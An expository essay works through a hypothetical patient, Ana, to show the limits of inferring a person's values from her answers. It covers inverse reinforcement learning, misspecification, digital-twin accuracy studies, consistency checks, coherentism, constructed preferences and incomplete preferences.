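Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any successful method needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. An obvious one is that people usually choose what is good for them. Few people would object to this assumption, and it excludes the anti-greedy planner.

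Assuming that the person usually chooses well is much less help with the operation, because both explanations fit that assumption. If the tester prefers whichever planner is closest to perfect rationality, they will always choose the weight explanation, and every steady fear will count as a value. To reach the fear explanation, the tester has to assume something more specific, such as that dread of nursing homes tends to distort judgement.

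How much an observer can learn also depends on the assumption they make. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still discovering what they like, such as a film viewer trying different genres. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which option is best, but no method can guarantee learning how much better it is than the others.

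The observer can learn more by assuming that the person eventually becomes *Boltzmann rational*, meaning they choose each option with a probability proportional to *e*^(β × its value), where a higher β means less randomness. Under the weight explanation, refusing is worth 19 to Ana and the operation is worth 17, so if β = 1, she has an 88% chance of refusing. An observer who knows β can work backwards from the 88% to the 2-point gap. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the values of all the options with this kind of reasoning, after fixing their sum.

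#### Learning the errors from tasks with known goals

A tester could measure a person's errors on tasks where the goal is obvious, instead of assuming what those errors are. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a server who earns 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise. Researchers can treat this goal as known, so they can infer the server's beliefs from the server's choices, given some restrictions on the form of those beliefs.

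In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulated people moving around a grid towards rewards. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some looked only a few steps ahead. The researchers trained a neural network to learn how the simulated person planned, then used it to infer unknown goals.

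Shah and colleagues had to assume that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. This doesn't rule out that the person's values are the reverse of those inferred, so they also either gave their neural network some tasks with known goals or assumed that the person was close to optimal. Learning how the person plans could work better than assuming the wrong planner, but the network's inaccuracy reduced performance by far more than this improved it. Better networks might reduce that loss, but they wouldn't remove the need for extra assumptions.

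For Ana, this approach could detect some kinds of fear but not others. Suppose 20 in 100 patients need nursing care after the operation, and Ana keeps estimating 60 in 100 even after seeing the figures. The tester has found an error, because the question has a right answer. But in the fear explanation, Ana gets the facts right and gives independence too much weight. To measure that error the same way, the tester would already need to know the right weight, which is what the tester is trying to find. Measuring her errors on unrelated tasks might not help either, because people probably have different biases on different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

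A bias can even help a tester who knows about it to infer a person's values. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, so the tester can't infer the preference from their behaviour. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a tester who knows about the optimism can infer which reward they prefer.

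#### Using shared judgements about mistakes

People often agree about what someone wants and where that person goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, because the no-free-lunch result applies to humans too. A tester could use those assumptions. If Ana's daughter, doctors and friends all say that Ana has never been able to think clearly about nursing homes, most people would take the fear explanation seriously.

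But people don't always agree on what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite a study of a puzzle about choosing between gambles. People disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If Ana's family agree about her mistakes, their agreement might reflect the family's outlook more than her errors.

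The tester could instead ask Ana whether she would disown the dread. This seems the most respectful approach, but her reply is another answer on the list π, so the theorem applies to it too. Her reply favours the fear explanation only if her judgements about her own errors are more reliable than her judgements about operations. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons for caution, including evidence that people have blind spots about their own biases and that the order of questions can change how they describe their values.

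Evidence about how someone reached a decision may help tell values from errors of judgement when the decision alone can't. In another example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think his cards are weak, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his cards are strong. Her call fits both explanations, but an observer who could read her decision procedure might see whether she relied on the odds or on Bob's confident manner. The observer would still have to know what each part of the procedure meant. Similarly, learning that Ana pictures her aunt whenever she thinks about surgery would not settle whether the memory distorts her judgement or reminds her of something she cares about.

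### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Any model of Ana's planner will be at least a little inaccurate. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student has probably underestimated the work. An AI system that attributed the missed deadline to a weakness for short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the paper so that the student could enjoy rewriting it.

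Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which inaccuracies in a model of how people choose are harmless. No inaccuracy is harmless if the model assumes that people always choose optimally. But the Boltzmann model still identifies the best options if the person chooses them more often than any others, even if the exact probabilities don't follow the formula. A wrong value of β is also harmless, because it changes only the scale of the inferred values. For example, if Ana refuses 88% of the time, refusing comes out 2 points ahead with β = 1 and 4 points ahead with β = 0.5.

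If fear explains Ana's refusals, the Boltzmann model's assumption that people choose the best options most often is false in her case. She refuses the operation 88% of the time although it would serve her values better, so using the model to infer her values gives the wrong answer. The method can tolerate a lot of random error, but it counts a steady bias as a value.

Skalse and Abate later proved, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), that a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred values. This holds for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with values, including the Boltzmann model. Suppose Ana values one plan only 0.02 points more than another. With β = 1, she would choose the better plan 50.5% of the time. If an unnoticed habit of picking the first-named plan lowered this to 49.5%, the model would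 infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate's measure of distance ignores the size of the gap and counts the two preferences as completely opposed. But choosing the worse plan would lose Ana only 0.02 points, so some of the errors the theorem counts as large matter little in practice.

Other results concern errors about what the person was taking into account. Any error in judging how heavily someone discounts the future, however small, can lead to very large errors in the inferred values. This applies to choices that affect later situations, so it doesn't carry over directly to a battery of separate questions. A slight error about the chances of different outcomes can be just as damaging, for the same reason that raising the chance of a longer life from 50% to 51% separated two profiles in the earlier operation example. Even an accurate planner may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability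 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that the behaviour of people whose preferences shift over time may not determine their best course of action.

These are worst-case results, and narrowing the range of possible values might exclude the worst cases, as long as the range still includes the person's real values. Some evidence also suggests that improving the planner is worthwhile. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues tested many models of human bias and found that a wrong model could lead to large errors in the inferred values, but that the errors shrank as the model became more accurate.

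## Checking that the coherent answers belong to this person

Ana's predicted answers can reveal something about her values only if they are the answers she would give. How much passing the consistency test should reassure the doctors about this depends on what else the predictor might be doing.

### What a pass does to the odds

The doctor in the earlier example was unsure whether the predictor reported Ana's ranking, a typical patient's ranking or random answers. That calculation assumed that coherent predictors always pass. They may occasionally make a mistake, so the table gives them a 95% chance of passing.

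| What the predictor does | Chance before the test | Chance of passing | Product | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks Ana | 50% | 95% | 0.475 | 61% |
| Describes an average patient | 30% | 95% | 0.285 | 36% |
| Answers at random | 20% | 12% | 0.024 | 3% |

Each figure in the last column is the product divided by the sum of the three products, which is 0.784. As in the earlier calculation, the odds that the predictor tracks Ana rather than the average patient stay at 5 to 3. A harder battery would add very little. Even if it ruled out every random predictor, the chance that the predictor tracks Ana would reach only 62.5%, and more questions of this kind could not raise it further.

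A pass is much stronger evidence when the main worry is incompetence. If the doctor had started with a 10% chance that the answers reflected Ana's values, 10% that they reflected the average patient's and 80% that they were random, a pass would have raised the chance that they reflected Ana's values from 10% to 33%.

A pass raises the chance of fidelity when a faithful predictor is more likely to pass than the alternatives are on average. This condition can fail if the battery includes a rule that Ana's judgements sometimes break, such as the rule that every extra year of life counts equally. A faithful predictor would sometimes break it too and might pass only 70% of the time, while a predictor that smooths out individual quirks might pass 95% of the time. If the doctor has already ruled out random answers, a pass would lower the chance that the predictor is faithful to Ana from 62.5% to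 55%.

Evidence can change the odds that a predictor tracks Ana rather than the average patient only if it is more likely under one of those possibilities than the other. Suppose Ana once told her doctor what she would choose in a situation where most patients choose otherwise. If a predictor that tracks her would match that answer 80% of the time, and one that describes the average patient would match it 20% of the time, a match raises the odds that the predictor tracks her from 5:3 to 20:3.

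### Agreement between witnesses

Philosophers have studied a more general version of this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, and many also claim that coherence is a sign of truth. Much of the debate is about witnesses whose accounts agree.

*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects. Suppose each witness names the real criminal 40% of the time and otherwise names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. If one witness names a suspect called Smith, the chance that he is guilty rises from 10% to 40%. If a second witness independently names him too, it rises to 80%.

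This works only under two conditions. First, each witness's statement must provide some evidence on its own. If both witnesses picked names at random, they would sometimes agree on Smith, but the chance that he is guilty would stay at 10%. Second, the witnesses must be independent: once we know who did it, knowing one witness's statement doesn't help us predict the other's. If the second witness merely repeats the first, the chance stays at 40%.

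The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann give a formula for the general case in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*. Suppose *n* independent sources each report one claim. Let *a*₀ be the chance, before anyone reports, that all the claims are true, and let *a*ᵢ be the chance that exactly *i* of them are false. Let *x* be how likely a source is to report a false claim, divided by how likely it is to report a true one. After the reports, the chance that all the claims are true is

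*a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₙ*x*ⁿ).

Our confidence therefore depends on three things: how plausible the claims were at the start (*a*₀), how reliable the sources are, and how coherent the claims are. Reliability, 1 − *x*, runs from 0 for sources that answer at random to 1 for sources that always tell the truth. Bovens and Hartmann measure coherence by comparing the result with what the same sources would have achieved if the claims had to be all true or all false.

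Their measure of coherence depends on how reliable the sources are. The table shows two invented sets of three claims about Ana, each with a 10% chance that all three claims are true.

| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | Confidence if *x* = 0.5 | Confidence if *x* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 10% | 10% | 0% | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Second set | 10% | 0% | 50% | 40% | 36% | 95% |

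The first set gains more from the reports when the sources are unreliable, and the second gains more when they are reliable, so we can't call either set more coherent without saying how reliable the sources are. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that we can rank only some sets of claims by coherence regardless of how reliable the sources are.

Bovens and Hartmann, and separately the philosopher Erik Olsson, also proved that no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of claims is more likely to be true, even if the sources are independent and partly reliable and everything else is equal. Philosophers call these impossibility results. Olsson's survey, *Bayesian Epistemology*, presents the work on coherence as a leading example of what probability theory can clarify.

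Ana's predictor doesn't even meet the conditions under which coherence helps, because its hundred answers all come from one source. If that source has fallen back on what the average patient would choose, it has probably done so for many questions at once, so its errors would be consistent with each other. Ana's daughter would be closer to a second source if she wrote down what she expected her mother to choose before seeing the predictor's answers. Even then, her guess would not be fully independent if she and the predictor had both relied on the same letters.

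### How closely digital twins match individuals

The doctor's 30% for the average patient was invented, but researchers have measured how often the problem occurs in *digital twins*. These are language models that use information about a named person to answer questions as that person. Their answers are meant to match the person's ordinary survey answers and choices, which may differ from the person's considered judgements.

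In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with people who had already answered over 500 questions about themselves. They gave each person's earlier answers to a language model, GPT-4.1, and asked it to answer the new questions as that person. The studies covered 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article.

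They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. For each outcome, they also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full personal data | 0.748 | 0.197 |
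| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model given no information about the person achieved 88% of the full twin's improvement over random answers. The difference between using full personal data and using demographics alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

The correlations are more favourable to the full twins. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen using the example of two people of similar background who rate themselves 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but only the full twins' answers show which person scores higher. Still, a correlation of about 0.2 is weak, and the best of the other models and settings the researchers tried reached only 0.232.

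Peng and colleagues also found that a full twin's answers differed, on average, by 25% of the scale from the person's, but by only 17.5% from those of the model given no information about the person. The twins did worse where people might want to make a good impression, and their answers seemed skewed towards socially desirable ones. This matters for Ana because people can also want to make a good impression when they choose treatments.

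### Stronger results, and what normalising does to them

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports better results. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each participant's first answer to a question without being shown that answer.

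Many people know this work for the claim that its simulations were 85% accurate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is a normalised figure. It is the simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. The last column of the table shows the current averages normalised in the same way.

| Prediction | Exact matches | Divided by 79.5% |
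|---|---|---|
| Random answer | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Normalising is reasonable because, if people change one answer in five within two weeks, no predictor should be expected to match every answer they gave on one particular day. But the normalised figure can mislead a reader who takes 0% as the score of a useless predictor. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone scores 75%, although it uses no information about the individual. From that baseline, the best simulation closes about two-thirds of the gap to the participants' own consistency, and the one based on demographics closes about 5%.

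A person's own consistency is also not a strict upper limit on how well a predictor can match their answers. Suppose Ana picks Plan B over Plan C 80% of the time, with each answer independent of the last. Two of her answers will match 68% of the time, but a predictor that always says "B" will match her 80% of the time, which gives it a normalised score of 118% (80/68). And consistency over two weeks doesn't show that an answer is a considered judgement, since someone may misunderstand a question the same way twice.

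Park and colleagues repeated Peng's test with 200 participants, checking whether simulations resemble the person or a generic model given no information about them. Simulations based on demographics matched the generic model's answers 75% of the time and the person's only 61% of the time. Simulations based on the person's interview and survey answers matched the generic model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. So detailed personal information can make a simulation resemble the individual more than it resembles the generic model.

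Several differences between the two studies could explain their results. Park and colleagues used a newer model and two-hour interviews, and they asked about attitudes that surveys and life stories tend to reveal. Peng and colleagues asked about a much wider range of tasks, many of them new. They also worried that Park's interviews contained answers to the survey questions. Park and colleagues checked 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions for overlap and removed 27 survey items. For the items they scored, the interviews contained the answer about one time in ten and some basis for inferring it about four times in ten. For the other half, the model had to get its answer from somewhere else, which is the situation Marchegiani warns about.

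Personal information didn't help predict participants' choices in games where they divided real money or decided whether to trust or cooperate with someone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation with the most personal information missed their choices by an average of 0.29, while guessing the sample average missed by 0.28. When participants repeated the games, their own choices differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show what values people express but not how those values affect what they do. Ana's treatment choices would also require her to give up one thing she values for another, so good results on attitude questions may not carry over to them.

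Three of the authors cofounded Simile, which sells simulations of people. A fourth holds equity in it, and a fifth cofounded a similar company. They report that they collected the data and did the initial analysis before either company existed, but revised the study afterwards.

### Knowing the group without knowing the person

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked whether researchers could use twins in place of some survey participants. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and found that twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average.

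Wang and colleagues explain this by imagining that someone takes simulated answers that match the human answers overall and reassigns them to people at random. The overall match is as good as before, but the answers now contain no information about individuals. If 78% of patients put independence ahead of length of life, and so do 78% of their simulated twins, shuffling the twins would leave those percentages unchanged, and 66% of the patients would still agree with their new twin by chance. Correcting the twins' average error would not help, because that would not add the missing information about individuals.

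Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar gap between two kinds of correlation. Across many questions, each person's answers had medium to large correlations with their twin's. When Zhang and Ma took one question at a time and compared answers across people, most correlations were below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were no better than chance. The first kind of correlation can be high even if the twin has no information about the person. If nearly everyone dislikes pain more than inconvenience, a twin that describes an average patient will share that pattern with Ana.

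In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models a person's Facebook posts and asked them to complete a 60-question personality test as that person. Adding the posts did not consistently make the models more accurate, and longer extracts did not reliably reduce the errors. The models did best for people with middling scores and often failed for those with extreme scores.

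When Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models a person's actual trait scores instead of posts, GPT-4 could play a coherent person. It was the best of the models at turning the scores into consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. But the study used older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and posts may reveal less than an interview. In Park's study, simulations based on interviews and surveys correlated at 0.86 with people's measured traits, compared with 0.73 for simulations based on demographics alone.

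Accuracy also depends on the kind of personal information the model has. He et al. found that a model shown examples of an annotator's past judgements could predict that annotator's judgements up to 9.9 percentage points more accurately than a generic model judge. The largest gains came from adding the annotator's spoken explanations of their decisions, while records of their clicks and reading often made the predictions worse. Annotators who disagreed more with the consensus were harder to predict. If the same is true of patients, predictors will be least reliable for the people an average answer would serve worst.

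### Twins that are more orderly than people

Several of these studies also found that twins' answers are more regular than human ones. In Park's study, pairs of survey questions had an average correlation strength of 0.12 for the participants, 0.21 for the best simulations and 0.36 for simulations based on demographics. One opinion is therefore a better predictor of the others for a simulated person than for a real one.

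Zhang and Ma found that twins reproduced many common human biases only weakly or not at all. In one task, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, apparently because harm from acting feels worse than harm from failing to act. For the five models with reported figures, between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused. In another task, every model always bet on the more likely outcome, compared with 30% of people.

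A correlation between opinions across a population is different from consistency within one person's choices, so none of these results shows that twins pass transitivity checks more often than people do. But the results make it more plausible that a generic predictor could pass some test batteries more easily than a faithful one. If Ana has an inconsistency that reflection would not remove, a predictor that never shows it misrepresents her.

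### When consistency does track accuracy

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) used finance questions to test how often consistent answers are wrong. These questions have correct answers and are not about anyone's values. Most come from professional exams, and the rest require calculations from financial tables. The researchers asked GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each question in several versions, for example by rewording it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text. They scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1 and counted 0.8 or more as high.

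| | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low consistency | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had high consistency. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Requiring perfect consistency hardly helped, because most of these errors already had perfect or near-perfect scores.

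The same table shows that consistency is useful evidence, since the odds of an error were about eight times as high when consistency was low. Both results can hold because about 90% of answers were highly consistent, so even a low error rate among them produces most of the errors. Keeping only the consistent answers would cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but most of the remaining errors would be consistent ones that more checks of this kind could not find.

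A second model did not provide much independent evidence either. If the two models had made mistakes independently, Zhang and colleagues would have expected both to be wrong on about 45 of the 4,264 items the models had in common. Both were wrong on 282, and consistently wrong on 159 of those.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* gives more encouraging evidence. It compares many forecasters, built from eight language models, on questions whose outcomes later became known. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

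Forecasters that were more consistent overall were also more accurate. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency, which was higher than the correlation between forecasting accuracy and a standard test of general knowledge. But the correlation varied greatly between checks. The best was a check on conditional probabilities, which requires the chance of P, multiplied by the chance of Q if P happens, to equal the chance of both. Its correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.92. The check that the chances of an event and its opposite add to 100% had a correlation of at least 0.60 on questions from prediction markets, but a negative one on questions from news articles.

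When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, the forecasts usually did better on those checks, but they did not reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks. A forecaster that always answers 50% would pass seven of the ten checks without using any information about the world, though it would fail the one on conditional probabilities. Part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

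The forecasting study tests whether more consistent forecasters are better overall, while the finance study measures how many of a strong model's errors are consistent. A tester could rightly use consistency to choose between a good forecaster and a poor one, and still find that most of the good one's mistakes are consistent.

This supports using a battery to screen out incompetent predictors of Ana, as does the doctor's calculation. It gives less support for using one to distinguish Ana from an average patient. Forecasters all predict the same events, so learning more about the world tends to make them more accurate and more consistent. But a predictor of patients can become more consistent by learning about patients in general, without becoming more accurate about Ana. Unlike a wrong answer about a bond, which is wrong for everyone, a steady wrong answer about Ana may be right for the average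 patient, so it will fit well with any other answers the predictor has based on that patient.

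## Deciding whether the person has one coherent set of values

The calculations so far assume that Ana has one value profile, even when nobody could find out which. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about who should receive donated kidneys, notes that computational approaches to such decisions assume people have stable, well-defined moral preferences. If Ana has no settled preference on some questions, a predictor could look coherent because it invents answers to them.

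### Discovering values or interpreting them

On a *realist* view, there is a fact about what Ana values, whether or not her answers reveal it. Her weight on length of life might be exactly 0.45, just as she has a blood pressure before anyone measures it. One reason to accept this view is that people seem to discover things about themselves. Someone may insist for years that money matters most to them, then turn down a better-paid job and realise they were wrong. But it is hard to say what fact about Ana could make her weight 0.45 rather than 0.46. If realism is right, at most one profile in the identified set is true, and the tester can't learn which from a pass.

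The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended versions of *interpretationism*. On this view, Ana values independence if that is part of the best overall interpretation of what she says and does. If weights of 0.44 and 0.48 made equally good sense of everything she would ever say or do, neither would be her true weight, and the tester would not be missing any fact about her. The doctors could then rely only on what the best interpretations have in common.

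Interpretationism implies that if fear and a strong preference for independence explained all of Ana's behaviour equally well, there would be no fact about whether fear had distorted her judgement when she refused the operation. Many people would find that hard to accept. An interpretationist can reply that the two explanations rarely work equally well once we consider everything else about her, such as how she reacts when someone points out her fear.

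Interpretation can also make a person's values look more coherent than they are. Interpreters usually look for a reading that makes the person mostly reasonable. If Ana praised hospitals in one letter and dreaded them in another, a predictor might use whichever attitude better fits her other letters. Its answers would then pass the consistency test without showing the conflict in her letters.

### Preferences that the question creates

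Psychologists have found that people often form a preference when someone asks for it. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. In the *preference reversals* that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971, people chose one option over another but gave the second a higher value when asked to put a number on each. Slovic later argued that people construct preferences from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. People can also choose differently when the same outcome is described as "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality".

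Suppose Ana is comparing two plans, (4, 6.4) and (8, 3), where the first number is length of life and the second is independence. She would choose (4, 6.4), but if she rated each plan out of 100, she would give (8, 3) the higher score. A realist would say that at least one answer misstates her values. If Ana constructs her preferences when asked, each answer may just be a result of how the question was put. If a consistency test required the two answers to match, a predictor that copied her reversal would fail, while one that removed it would pass. Ana might correct one of the answers on reflection, but which one could depend on how the tester presented the conflict.

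Some answers, which researchers call *non-attitudes*, have no preference behind them. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. People may answer such questions to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option can change survey results greatly.

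Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar problems in ratings of chatbot answers, which developers use to train language models. In the PRISM dataset, they found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs, or 20%. They then examined 44 cases in which the items were identical but the ratings differed by that much, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person once gave 87 points and once gave 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

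These figures don't show how often people lack a view, because the researchers chose the 44 cases because they showed disagreement, and had to judge which category each belonged to. Rating a greeting also matters much less than choosing a treatment. But treatment choices are often unfamiliar and involve conflicting values, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to give unstable answers to such questions.

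It is reasonable to treat stability over time and across wordings as a sign of a genuine preference when the answers are Ana's own. If she gave the same answer months apart, she would be more likely to have a real view. The predictor's stability is not evidence that she has one, because the predictor could answer "Plan B" every time to a question on which Ana would keep changing her mind.

### Reflection with more than one stopping point

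The definition of a considered judgement allows reflection to lead to more than one answer. The philosopher John Rawls used the term *reflective equilibrium* for the state a person reaches by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

Suppose Ana believes she shouldn't become a burden to her daughter, but also judges that she would want another year of life even if her daughter had to care for her. She could give up that judgement or decide that a year of care is not too great a burden. Either change would make her views coherent, and which one she makes might depend on whether she thinks first about her daughter's job or about her grandchildren.

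The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that reflective equilibrium isn't enough to make a moral view reasonable. Someone might start with the considered judgement that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random, and still hold it after following the method perfectly. Their argument concerns moral truth, so it doesn't directly show that Ana could be wrong about her own values. One could say that a stable view she reaches after careful reflection is simply what she values. On that view, if she could reach two such views, both would equally be her values. A realist could answer that only one of them reflects what she valued all along.

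If Ana could reach either view, a predictor could pass every consistency check while describing only one of them. A tester could look for this by presenting the same considerations to the predictor in several orders. Different final answers would be a warning, but they might come from the language model's sensitivity to order rather than from anything about Ana.

### When neither plan ranks above the other

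In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann doubted that rationality requires *completeness*, which means that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them (Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*).

Ana's earlier answers didn't settle the choice between (8, 3) and (4, 6.4). Suppose she is now awake, understands both plans, has taken her time, and still doesn't rank either above the other. To find out whether she is indifferent, the tester can improve one plan slightly. If a better wheelchair raised the first plan to (8, 3.1), she would prefer it to (8, 3). If she were indifferent between (8, 3) and (4, 6.4), she would also have to prefer (8, 3.1) to (4, 6.4). If she still doesn't rank either of those two above the other, she has a *preferential gap*.

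Economists often represent such gaps with a set of utility functions. The person prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks the first higher. For Ana, the set could contain every weight on length from 0.429 to 0.5. The table shows two of these weights.

| Plan | Score if *w* = 0.44 | Score if *w* = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 6.4) | 5.34 | 5.25 |
| (8, 3) | 5.20 | 5.40 |
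| (8, 3.1) | 5.26 | 5.45 |
| (8, 3.5) | 5.48 | 5.66 |

Improving the first plan slightly, to (8, 3.1), doesn't make it better at every weight, but improving it more, to (8, 3.5), does. So even when there is a gap, a large enough improvement to one plan can make it the better one.

These are the same weights that formed Ana's identified set earlier, when she had one weight and the tester didn't know which. Now the whole range describes her values, and no further question could narrow it without changing her values. However, the test with the wheelchair doesn't prove that she has a gap, because a realist could say that she has an exact preference but can't tell what it is.

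Ana may have to pick a plan without ranking it above the other. Her choice then doesn't show that her preferences are complete, although *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that a common defence of completeness is that people do choose in the end. If she tosses a coin whenever she has a gap, she might pick (8, 3) over (4, 6.4), then (4, 6.4) over (8, 3.1). Since she prefers (8, 3.1) to (8, 3), her three choices would form a cycle. This would happen one time in four, even though she never picks a plan she considers worse than the alternative. A predictor that reproduced her choices would therefore sometimes fail the transitivity check, while one that filled the gap with an invented preference would always pass.

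### Whether gaps leave a person open to losses

Defenders of completeness argue that gaps in a person's preferences let them make a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Suppose Ana starts with (8, 3.1), swaps it for (4, 6.4), then swaps that for (8, 3). Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with less independence than she started with and the same amount of life. Philosophers call this outcome *dominated*, because an available alternative was better in some respect she cares about and worse in none.

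Some writers go further and claim that "coherence theorems" prove that anyone who doesn't maximise a utility function risks losses from trading. Critics reply that the usual theorems don't prove this. The theorems of Debreu, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage assume completeness, and none of them concerns such losses.

The critics also point out that Ana's preferences never force her to make both swaps. She can follow the rule of never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up (8, 3.1), she would refuse (8, 3) and keep (4, 6.4). Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, since she doesn't prefer (8, 3) to (4, 6.4). She can always follow the rule without acting against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can plan ahead.

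One objection is that the rule makes Ana's choice depend on her past choices. Two patients with identical values could both hold (4, 6.4), but only the one who had given up (8, 3.1) would have to refuse (8, 3). A defender can reply that Ana's values permit either choice, so she can reasonably use her history to choose between them.

A more serious objection is that people often don't know what trades are coming. Suppose Ana has (5, 5), and someone offers her 4 more points of length for 3.2 points of independence. She has no settled view and declines. Later, someone offers her 3.8 points of independence for 4 points of length, and she declines again. Accepting both would have given her (5, 5.6). Had she known about both offers, the rule would have kept her from ending up with (5, 5), which is worse than the (5, 5.6) she would have turned down by declining the first. One can blame her loss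 on missing information, but a person with a fixed weight of 0.46 would have accepted both offers without knowing what came next.

Ana could decide in advance to accept any offer of either kind. It is less clear that she should if she will receive only one of the two, each with a 50% chance. On average, this policy leaves length unchanged and adds 0.3 points of independence, so it is better under every weight in her set. But she doesn't prefer either possible result, (9, 1.8) or (1, 8.8), to what she has now.

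Lederman uses a similar example with apples and oranges to show that two attractive principles conflict when preferences are incomplete, given plausible assumptions about which options have gaps between them. One is independence, the rule about mixing lotteries in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The other, *Negative Dominance*, says that a person should prefer one lottery to another only if they prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Lederman keeps Negative Dominance, gives up independence, and shows that a theory of this kind is consistent. So a tester who allows for gaps may also have to reconsider the battery's rules about risk.

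### Hard choices and conflicting values

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such options *on a par*. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) describes her account of these *hard choices*. One may as well toss a coin between equally good options, but when options are on a par, a person can still choose for a reason, because committing to one gives them reasons they didn't have before. Ana might commit herself to being the kind of person who stays at home, which would give her a reason to stay (4, 6.4).

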